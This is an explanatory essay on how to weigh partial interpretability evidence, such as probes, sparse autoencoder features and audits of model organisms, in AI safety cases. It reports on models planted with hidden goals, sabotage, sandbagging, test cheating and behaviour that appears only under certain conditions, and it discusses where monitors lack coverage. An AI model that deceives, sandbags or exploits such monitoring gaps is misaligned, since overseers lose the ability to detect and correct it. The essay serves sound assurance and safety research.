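# Combining partial interpretability evidence numerically in assurance arguments

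## Assurance arguments, interpretability checks and the meaning of credit

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a "safety case". Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations have written such cases for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have taken a serious interest in them for the most capable AI models. A case about an AI model has to rely on several kinds of evidence, all of them imperfect. Developers measure what the model can do, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and researchers may look inside the model with tools that find some problems and miss others. Someone then has to judge how strongly the combined evidence supports the case. Probability theory, software reliability and safety engineering each have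 numerical methods for making that judgement, and they treat an incomplete tool quite differently.

### The parts of an assurance case

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case is a structured argument and a body of evidence that together show, convincingly and understandably, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. In the paper's sketch for a model open to anyone with a free online account, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing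 an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reader otherwise.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The approach spread partly because detailed rules had worked poorly. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), recounts how a British committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that such rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date around the time they took effect. A safety case makes the operator responsible for finding the hazards, choosing the controls and explaining why they suffice. The practice is still new in AI, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier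 AI training* (2026) describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

An assurance argument divides a broad top claim into narrower subclaims until each one is supported by evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add the sideclaim, a condition that must hold for a reasoning step to be valid, such as completeness or independence. They also distinguish a measured claim, which records what a test produced, from a useful claim, which states what that result means for the system. In their example, the measured claim is that tests exercised a program's code to a specified level, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code.

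For an AI model, the measured claim might be that a scan of the model's internals detected nothing, and the useful claim might be that the model has no hidden dangerous goal. The measured claim can be beyond dispute while the useful claim is false. The obvious sideclaim to justify inferring the useful claim from the measured one is that the scan could have detected every form such a goal might take, which is hard to defend for a tool with known gaps.

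Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases present a model as safe because the developer tested it at the point of deployment and could find nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. A clean scan is the kind of evidence they distrust when a case rests on it alone. Their objection doesn't make the scan worthless, but it does mean that developers have to state openly in the safety case how much weight they give it.

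### Confidence in the top claim

Top claims are often flat statements that are either true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the example of the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and observe that in practice nobody can assert this unequivocally. In their analogy, a weather forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such predictions have failed one time in twenty, so the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident". That figure describes how far to trust the forecasting and is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast itself contains a probability.

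Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, where to put the uncertainty. They can make a very strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", with modest confidence, or a weaker claim that includes a number, such as "the probability of harm above this size is at most Z%", with more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call a number within the claim internal and a number expressing confidence in the claim external. Some nuclear systems have a top claim with an internal number, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) also use an internal number in *Safety Cases*, where the claim in an AI safety case is that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.

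Bloomfield and Rushby use subjective probability for the external number. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's estimate of the probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus that. They separate uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence is conclusive. Doubt about whether a model has a hidden goal is uncertainty about the world, because the model either has the goal or lacks it, and only the assessor's knowledge is incomplete.

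Some specialists think these numbers do harm. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this. They cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantified risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals. They also cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently, with bad results. Both sides would probably accept using a calculation to expose an assumption so that people can debate it. They disagree about whether a calculated confidence of 97% should ever be grounds for releasing a system.

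### Interpretability checks

Neural networks learn their own internal procedures during training, and their developers almost never know what those procedures are. Interpretability researchers try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take a network apart and ask what each component does, or start from a concept, such as deception, and look for components that correspond to it. Much of this work involves reading activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. An interpretability check is any test that reads a model's activations or its weights (the numbers fixed by training) to look for a hazard, meaning the condition the check is meant to detect.

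The simplest such tool is the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a small model trained on the hidden states, or activations, of the model being monitored. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the groups apart. The probe then scores new inputs, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. Probes need little extra computation because the large model has already computed the activations.

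Unlike probes, which need a concept chosen in advance, sparse autoencoders learn without labels to break activations into a dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and a person can interpret many of them. Auditors can then see which features a suspect model uses. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes recent audits in which investigators receive a model with a hidden objective and try to find the root cause using behavioural tests, data analysis and dictionary features.

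In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, one tool shows an automated auditor the dictionary features that are active on 50 fixed prompts at layer 50 of the network. The tool keeps the 50 strongest features at each position in the text, and a second language model removes those that appear to be merely syntactic. The tool will therefore miss any behaviour that leaves no trace on those prompts or at that layer.

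Researchers also disagree about how much such features help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. They skipped sparse autoencoders for lack of time, but the researchers applied the method later and found suspicious features in some sandbagging models, related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers remained largely divided on whether these features would have helped the auditors.

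### Coverage and sensitivity

A check can miss a hazard because its specification doesn't cover that hazard or because its implementation is faulty. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, study programs paired with a checker that raises an alarm when the output looks wrong. In their example, the program computes the sine of a number *x* between 0 and 2, and the checker raises an alarm if the answer exceeds 1 or exceeds *x* by more than a small margin. Suppose that *x* is 1.2 and the program returns 0.3 instead of about 0.93. The checker raises no alarm, although it is working exactly as specified. Popov and Strigini call such a checker partial, in contrast to a complete checker, which misses an error only when its implementation is faulty.

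Two terms keep these apart:

- Coverage is the probability, given that the hazard exists, that it has a form the check could see at all.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the check reports the hazard when the hazard lies inside its coverage.

The product of coverage and sensitivity is the probability that the check reports a hazard that exists. One minus this product is the miss rate, the probability that the check doesn't report an existing hazard. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Popov and Strigini use "coverage factor" for the whole detection probability, which here is coverage times sensitivity. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) uses "coverage" more broadly still, for how well the situations in an analysis represent those the system will meet in operation.

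Two checks with the same miss rate can deserve different treatment. A check with 60% coverage and 90% sensitivity detects 54% of hazards and misses 46%, and so does a check with 90% coverage and 60% sensitivity. If each check is run twice and misses inside the coverage happen at random, the check with broad coverage misses about 24%. The check with narrow coverage still misses about 41%, because 40% of hazards have forms that it cannot detect on any number of runs.

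Distinguishing coverage from sensitivity takes some judgement. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones. An assessor could record this as low sensitivity on long inputs or exclude long inputs from coverage. Either is defensible, as long as the assessor does not count the same failures twice.

### Evidence before release and a barrier in operation

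An assurance case can use the same probe as evidence or as a barrier. A probe run before release is evidence, because it changes what the assessor believes about the model without changing the model. A probe run as a monitor in operation is a barrier, because its alarms let the developer stop some harmful acts before they do damage. Avižienis and colleagues make a similar distinction for dependable computing as a whole, between analysis, which aims at confidence in a system, and provision, which aims to make the system trustworthy. AISI also separates interpretability used only to detect misalignment from interpretability used as a mitigation, though by mitigation it means removing the misalignment.

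One example of a barrier is the probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It scores each token, or fragment of text, as a language model reads and writes. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations. In a replay of attacks by outside testers, the estimated share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, if every attack flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked.

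Those last two figures are rates of events, and the barrier cuts the rate by a factor of about fifteen. They do not show whether the model has a hidden goal, and a week without alerts from the monitor does not remove one. The evidence role needs arithmetic for revising a belief about a fixed fact, while the barrier role needs arithmetic for the share of harmful acts that get through. Coverage matters in both roles. In operation, if a model's hidden goal has a form that the monitor cannot detect, the monitor misses every act that results from it, so an average miss rate is a poor guide to the miss rate for that model.

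### The running example

A small example with invented numbers helps compare the methods. A developer is about to release a model, and the hazard is that it may have a hidden dangerous goal. The developer first runs an interpretability check and a behavioural audit, in which testers study what the model does without looking inside it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of the hazard, before any test | 5% |
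| Coverage of the interpretability check | 60% |
| Sensitivity inside that coverage | 90% |
| Miss rate of the interpretability check | 1 − 0.60 × 0.90 = 46% |
| Miss rate of the behavioural audit | 30% |
| False alarms, either test | none, at first |

The last line assumes no false alarms for simplicity. An alarm is then conclusive, and only a clean result needs interpretation. Real tools trade off misses against false alarms, as the 5% setting of Alfano and colleagues shows.

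The calculations need very little probability theory. A probability is a number between 0 and 1. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B holds. The miss rate, P(clean result | hazard) = 0.46, is a conditional probability. It differs from P(hazard | clean result), which the developer wants to know, and confusing the two is a common mistake. The probability that A and B both hold is P(A) × P(B | A). This reduces to P(A) × P(B) only when A and B are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the other. Odds express a probability *p* as the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, so a 5% probability equals odds of 1 to 19.

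Among 1,000 models in the same position, 50 would have the hazard. In 30 of those, the hazard would take a form that the check can detect, and the check would report 27 and miss 3. In the other 20, it would take a form that the check cannot detect. So 23 dangerous models would get a clean result, along with all 950 harmless ones. The behavioural audit on its own would miss 15 of the 50. The figures don't determine how many of those 15 are also among the 23, which could be anywhere from none to all. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from their different assumptions about that overlap.

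The same counts show the danger of counting one tool in both roles. If the developer runs the check before release, gets a clean result, and then installs the same check as a monitor, between 40% and 46% of dangerous models will get past both. The 20 models with an invisible form, which are 40% of the 50, are certain to do so, and the rest of the figure depends on how many of the 3 other earlier misses the monitor catches. An assessor who multiplied 46% by 46% would wrongly conclude that only 21% get past both. A monitor may still deserve some credit of its own, since it runs on inputs that no tester thought of. That credit is the share it would catch of what the first run missed, which the assessor has to estimate separately.

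Credit here means how far a check's result lowers the stated doubt or risk under a given method. Bayes' rule, the multiplication of failure rates, the confidence formulas of structured arguments and the conservative methods of software reliability can all start from the developer's 5%. The question for each is how far a clean result from this check lowers that figure.

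## What a clean result from an incomplete check is worth under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is simplest in odds. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the developer in the example, the claim is that the model has no hidden dangerous goal, and the evidence is a clean interpretability check.

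### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

If the model is harmless, the check comes back clean unless it raises a false alarm, so the probability of a clean result is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate. If the model has the hazard, the probability of a clean result is the miss rate, 1 − *cs*, where *c* is coverage and *s* is sensitivity. Therefore:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *cs*)

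With no false alarms, 60% coverage and 90% sensitivity, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.46, or about 2.17. A clean result therefore raises the odds that the model is free of the hazard from 19:1 to about 41:1, and the probability that it has the hazard falls from 5% to about 2.4%. The earlier count of 1,000 models gives the same answer, since 23 of the 973 with a clean result have the hazard.

A false alarm rate of 5% changes this very little. The ratio drops to 0.95/0.46, about 2.07, and doubt after a clean result is about 2.5%. (This assumes that false alarms occur only on harmless models. If they are just as common on models whose hidden goal the check can't see, the check flags a few of those by luck, and the figure is 2.4% again.)

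False alarms matter much more when the check raises an alarm than when it gives a clean result. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses the standard medical example. A test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population has the disease. Someone who tests positive has roughly a 10% chance of being ill, but people's average answer is 85%. In the developer's case, the check would correctly flag 27 of the 1,000 models and wrongly flag 47 or 48, so an alarm would mean a 36% chance of a hidden goal.

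That is still a big change from 5%. An alarm multiplies the odds of the hazard by 10.8, while a clean result only divides them by 2.07. A tool with gaps can be good at confirming a problem and poor at ruling one out. If a tool has found real problems in other models, the developer has good reason to take its alarms seriously but has learned little about how far to trust its clean results.

### How coverage caps the credit

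Suppose that engineers perfect the check within its coverage, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 100%. The miss rate is then 1 − *c*, and with no false alarms the likelihood ratio is:

1 / (1 − *c*)

At 60% coverage, a clean result can reduce the odds of a problem by a factor of at most 2.5, and false alarms can't raise that limit. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lower the developer's doubt from 2.4% to 2.1%. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% while leaving sensitivity at 90% would lower it to about 1.5%.

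| Coverage | Largest factor by which a clean result can cut the odds of the hazard | Lowest possible doubt, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.05% |

An assessor can also use the formula to find the coverage a check would need. For this one check to reduce doubt from 5% to 0.1%, the odds would have to fall by a factor of about 53, which requires coverage of at least 98% even with perfect sensitivity. That is very demanding for a tool with known gaps, and the assessor can see this before anyone has measured the sensitivity.

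Running the same tool again doesn't raise the ceiling on how much evidence clean results can provide. If misses inside the coverage happen at random, the probability that a model with the hazard passes all *n* runs is (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)ⁿ. The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but the probability never falls below 1 − *c*. Multiplying the overall miss rates of the runs understates this probability, and the error grows with every run.

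| Clean runs | Doubt | Doubt if the assessor multiplies miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36% | 2.36% |
| 2 | 2.09% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 2.06% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 2.06% | 0.002% |

Even the small improvement from the second run depends on the misses varying randomly between runs. Many interpretability tools give the same output every time they process the same texts, so a second run on those texts adds no evidence.

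Bloomfield and Rushby derive a more general version of this point. Once an assessor has accepted one item of evidence, a second item raises confidence in the claim by this factor:

P(second item | claim and first item) / P(second item | first item)

The factor is large only if the second item would be surprising given the first item alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After one clean scan, the developer should expect another with a probability of about 99.7%, so seeing it raises confidence by less than a third of a percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software testing, where another success is unsurprising after a run of successes. They recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it.

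Whether a check counts as "the same tool" depends on which forms of the hazard it can detect. The dictionary-feature tool in *AuditBench* reads one layer of the network on 50 fixed prompts. Running it on those prompts again would not change coverage. Running it on 500 new prompts might increase coverage by exposing behaviours that the original 50 never triggered. But the developer would have to argue for that increase and can't infer it from the number of runs.

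### When coverage is itself uncertain

Nobody knows the exact coverage of an interpretability check, because a hidden goal might take forms nobody has thought of. Researchers usually have to estimate coverage from model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

Suppose an assessor thinks that coverage is either 30% or 90%, with equal probability. With 90% sensitivity, the miss rate is 73% at the lower coverage and 19% at the higher. The average is 46%, the same as for a known coverage of 60%, so doubt again falls to 2.4%. For a clean result, only the average coverage matters, as long as the uncertainty about coverage is independent of whether this model has the hazard.

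The safe procedure is to average the miss rates first and then take the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 in the bad case and 5.3 in the good case, and an assessor who used the average of those, 3.3, would report a doubt of 1.6%, which is too low. The good case pulls the average up because the ratio grows steeply as coverage approaches 100%.

Doubt could also be well above or below 2.4%, depending on the true coverage. It is 3.7% if coverage is 30% and 1.0% if coverage is 90%. A cautious assessor might want to report the 3.7% as well, especially if the release decision would differ between the two figures. If the assessor has no idea about coverage and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, average coverage is 50% and doubt falls only to 2.8%. An assessor who assumes the worst value in that range must give the check no credit, because a check with zero coverage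 comes back clean on every model.

Clean results don't resolve the uncertainty about coverage either. In the two-case example, a clean result raises the probability of the bad case from 50% to about 50.7%. The change is small because nearly all clean results come from harmless models, which would pass at any level of coverage. The probability rises because a check with low coverage comes back clean slightly more often. So a developer whose last several models all passed has learned almost nothing about the check's coverage. To learn about it, the developer would need to run the check on models known to have the hazard.

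### Good's measure of evidential weight

After the clean result, the developer can report 97.6% confidence that the model has no hidden goal, but it was already 95% confident before running the check. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the posterior (the probability after the evidence) may be high only because the prior was high, in which case the evidence has done little to justify the claim. They want assessors to consider the weight of the evidence as well as the posterior.

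There are several ways to measure weight. One measure comes from the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War, and it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

Good's measure = log [ P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | claim is false) ]

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a piece of evidence equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate items add up if the items are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Turing's unit of weight, the ban, is a factor of ten in the odds. The developer's clean result is worth about 0.34 bans, and the maximum for a clean result at 60% coverage is 0.40 bans. Reducing doubt from 5% to 0.1% needs about 1.7 bans.

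In practice, people who disagree about the model can still agree on how strong the tool's evidence is. After the clean result, a sceptic who started with a 50% probability of a hidden goal is at about 32%, while the developer is at 2.4%. Both should count the result as 0.34 bans of evidence against a hidden goal. If they don't, they disagree about coverage, sensitivity or false alarms, and they can argue about that separately from their priors.

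To use Good's measure, the assessor must also estimate the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby value this because it requires people to think from the opposite point of view. Here the assessor must estimate how often a model with a hidden goal would pass the check, and that figure, 46%, depends on the check's coverage. An assessor who only has to state a final confidence can skip this estimate.

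An example from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) shows how much this question can change a judgement. It concerns a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether a program's output in a test is correct. The evidence that the oracle is sound is that engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed a little since then, this seemingly strong evidence has zero weight without further information, because the old validation would look the same whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements correctly. The same argument applies to a probe that researchers validated on last year's model, if the new model might represent a hidden goal differently.

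Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to weigh evidence by how much it supports the useful claim, not the measured one. The clean scan provides 0.34 bans of evidence for the useful claim, that the model has no hidden goal.

None of this requires precise numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against them. They think rough grades such as low, medium and high bring most of the benefit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) followed that advice in examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The evidence included eleven tests of situational awareness, roughly the model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. Nine of the eleven were variations on one pattern, in which the model has to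 realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers did not count the tests as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

The model's failures were moderate evidence that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours in those tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the situational awareness that would matter in use, because that ability could take forms the tests don't cover. The tests were behavioural, but the reasoning behind the coverage ceiling for interpretability checks applies to them too. If many of the possible forms lie outside the tests, a model that has the ability will often fail them, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

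Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues chose not to publish likelihood ratios because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". In earlier work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues were slightly more hopeful, and expected comparative judgements to help with deployment decisions even if nobody could trust the absolute probabilities.

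These are good reasons to distrust a weight of 0.34 bans as a measurement, since the 60% behind it would be somebody's guess, but weaker reasons to avoid the calculation. An assessor who doesn't believe the 60% can still calculate the coverage the release decision would need, and then ask whether anyone would defend that figure.

### Roger Grosse's sketch and the fivefold reduction

A public exchange about a proposed safety case from 2024 included a numerical estimate for a check of this kind. Roger Grosse had published three sketches of safety cases on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They were for future models at ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the level at which a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Grosse stressed that the sketches were not official plans and that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

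One of the three relied on interpretability. Researchers would use dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, to find features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The developer would monitor those features while the model was in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. The supporting evidence would come from model organisms. In the imagined ablation study, deactivating the features of concern stopped the harmful behaviour in every organism.

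The sketch's very strong conclusion from this was that the model would be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering the monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. Such a check would have 100% coverage and 100% sensitivity, and its credit would have no ceiling because no attempt could get past it.

One commenter objected that ablation studies can't support a claim of necessity. If switching off a feature stops the sabotage in a model organism, the feature contributed to the sabotage in that organism. Another model might produce sabotage through an unknown combination of features, features the researchers had missed, or some mechanism that isn't well described as features at all. The commenter accepted that the experiments would provide some evidence, but expected it to weaken over time, since more intelligent systems can probably find more ways to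 cause sabotage. In effect, the commenter was arguing that coverage is below 100% and will fall as models improve. The objection seems right, because an ablation study can show that coverage includes the organisms' forms of sabotage but can't rule out other forms.

Another commenter replied that, under certain conditions, they would be fairly confident (more than about 80%) that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developer. The commenter added that this would cut the risk from the deployment more than fivefold. The second figure follows from the first, because if the monitor catches 80% of attempts, 20% get through, and 1/0.20 is 5. The developer's own check catches 54%, so it would cut the risk by a factor of 1/0.46, or 2.17.

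The commenter attached several conditions to the estimate:

- The feature must be necessary for the bad behaviour in every case, across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms.
- Researchers must have found it with very little optimisation on those cases, so that it isn't merely fitted to them.
- An alarm must lead to convincing proof of wrongdoing and to a shutdown.

The last condition affects the size of the reduction. If the developer acted on only 90% of alarms, the monitor would stop 72% of attempts and the reduction would be about 3.6 times. The commenter also doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried that it might raise too many false alarms. The commenter worried too that the model organisms might cooperate to mislead the researchers by routing their attempts through one feature, but thought this would be hard for models at that level. So the fivefold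 reduction is what a successful research programme might achieve, and the commenter didn't expect the programme to succeed.

Another commenter gave the evidence less weight. The sketch had only three model organisms, and their naive guess was that even after succeeding on all three, the monitoring would have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. If that is right, monitoring reduces the risk at most threefold, however well it works otherwise.

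Both estimates treat the check as a barrier that stops the harmful acts it detects, and the fivefold reduction applies to the acts that succeed. How much harm the check prevents depends on whether its misses are correlated. Suppose that a model would make ten attempts, and that the first alarm leads to a shutdown. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of going undetected, the model succeeds 0.25 times on average, a fortyfold reduction from ten. If instead there is a 20% chance that the monitor cannot detect any of this model's attempts, the model succeeds twice on average, a fivefold reduction. The chance of at least one success is 20% in both cases, so if a single success is enough to cause the harm, the check reduces the risk fivefold in either case.

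A quiet monitor is evidence that a model is harmless only if a dangerous model would have tried something. Suppose a model with a hidden goal has a 10% chance of making an attempt in its first month, and the monitor has an 80% chance of catching a single attempt. Such a model would get through the month without an alarm 92% of the time, so the detection rate to use in Bayes' rule is 8%, not 80%. If the developer initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model had a hidden goal, a quiet month would lower that to 4.6%.

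## Where detection rates and coverage figures come from

The figures for the developer's interpretability check, 60% coverage and 90% sensitivity, were invented, and a real developer would need a source for them. The obvious way to measure a miss rate is to run the check on many models that have the hazard and count the clean results, but nobody has a collection of models that developed hidden dangerous goals on their own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same shortage for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to test a deception detector.

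So researchers run the check on model organisms instead, and record whether it finds the flaw they planted.

### Auditing games and benchmarks

In a blind auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers planted in it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one on a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored it in training. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found the objective. That is a detection rate of 75% across teams, but all four were tested on the same flaw, so it is weak evidence of how often they would find other flaws.

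*AuditBench* widened the range of flaws and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. It planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It used two methods to train in each behaviour and then two more to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had to submit ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

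The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The interpretability tools helped less, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, success was slightly lower with these tools than with chat alone. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. A developer can't derive a single miss rate from these results without deciding which group a naturally flawed model would resemble, and the researchers say that nobody knows.

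Results for single behaviours varied even more. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. None of the interpretability tools helped it find a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. In a third case, a model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A miss rate therefore depends on both the tool and whoever reads its output, so a developer who changes the reader has to measure it again.

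The scores also differ from the probability used in Bayes' rule. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so it never reports finding nothing. To use the tool in an assurance case, a developer would need a rule for when a guess counts as an alarm, and would have to test it on harmless models too.

### The exercises behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview report

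Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview. It includes tests of Anthropic's auditing process on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic counts four such exercises and reports that audits detected misaligned models in all but the latest. A footnote describes four earlier studies, and the table adds the latest exercise.

| Planted flaw | Result |
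|---|---|
| One model with a subtle flaw, which its makers worked hard to conceal | Human investigators found it |
| Ten odd behaviours, each set by a written instruction to the model | An automated audit found 7 |
| Four subtly misaligned models from realistic variants of normal training | The audit rated all 4 worse than comparison models |
| Three models trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | A human and an auditing agent found all 3 and flagged neither of 2 harmless models |
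| One model that misbehaved only in certain conditions of use (the latest) | The audit missed it |

Together, these give 15 detections in 19 cases, or 79%. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 58% (the 95% lower bound), and that calculation treats the cases as independent draws from one population. They are not, because the auditors, methods and models changed from study to study, and ten of the cases come from a single study. The tests also differed in difficulty. Anthropic says that only the first involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to discover. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) draws a suitably narrow conclusion from the fourth test, that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company.

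The one miss may be the most informative result. Anthropic considers it consistent with its general view that an audit may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never on the audit's inputs or in internal trial use. In other words, the flaw was outside the audit's coverage. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. An assessor could reasonably lower their estimate of the audit's coverage after this, but one miss doesn't show by how much. The exercises tested auditing as a whole, so they provide no separate miss rate for the interpretability tools.

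### Probes on unfamiliar data

Tests of deception probes have far larger samples, because each model response counts as a case. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a standard probe on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten deception datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of truth, such as logical and empirical truth. They tested these probes on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a dataset where the user expects false statements. Yoo and Skapars (2026),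 in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

| Study | AUROC, trained on the same kind of data | AUROC, trained on a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.689 on average, 0.374 at worst |
| Ying and colleagues | above 0.95 | about 0.55 on the two unfamiliar kinds of lying |
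| Yoo and Skapars | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.87 |

The activations usually contain the information a probe needs, but the probe has learned to use other information. Ying and colleagues got good results on every kind of lie by training one probe on all of them together. This approach is encouraging for a developer who can list the kinds of deception that matter, but it needs examples of each, so it can't be relied on for kinds nobody has listed.

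An AUROC is not a detection rate either. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies told by four open models. In one dataset, the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions when they do know them. One probe ranked these lies well above the honest answers, yet flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses. When the researchers instead set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If a check had a 47% detection rate for the developer's hazard, a clean result would divide the odds of the hazard by only about 1.9.

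Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change its reported detection rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known probe whose makers had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. They found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. A clean result divides the odds of deception by about 25 if the detection rate is 96%, but only by about 3.7 if it is 73.2%.

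Cooney and colleagues also compared lie detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on models told to lie and models trained to lie. For the three detectors that used activations or the probabilities a model gives to its answers, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. At 0.50, a clean result is no evidence of honesty, because the detector clears the same share of lies as of honest answers.

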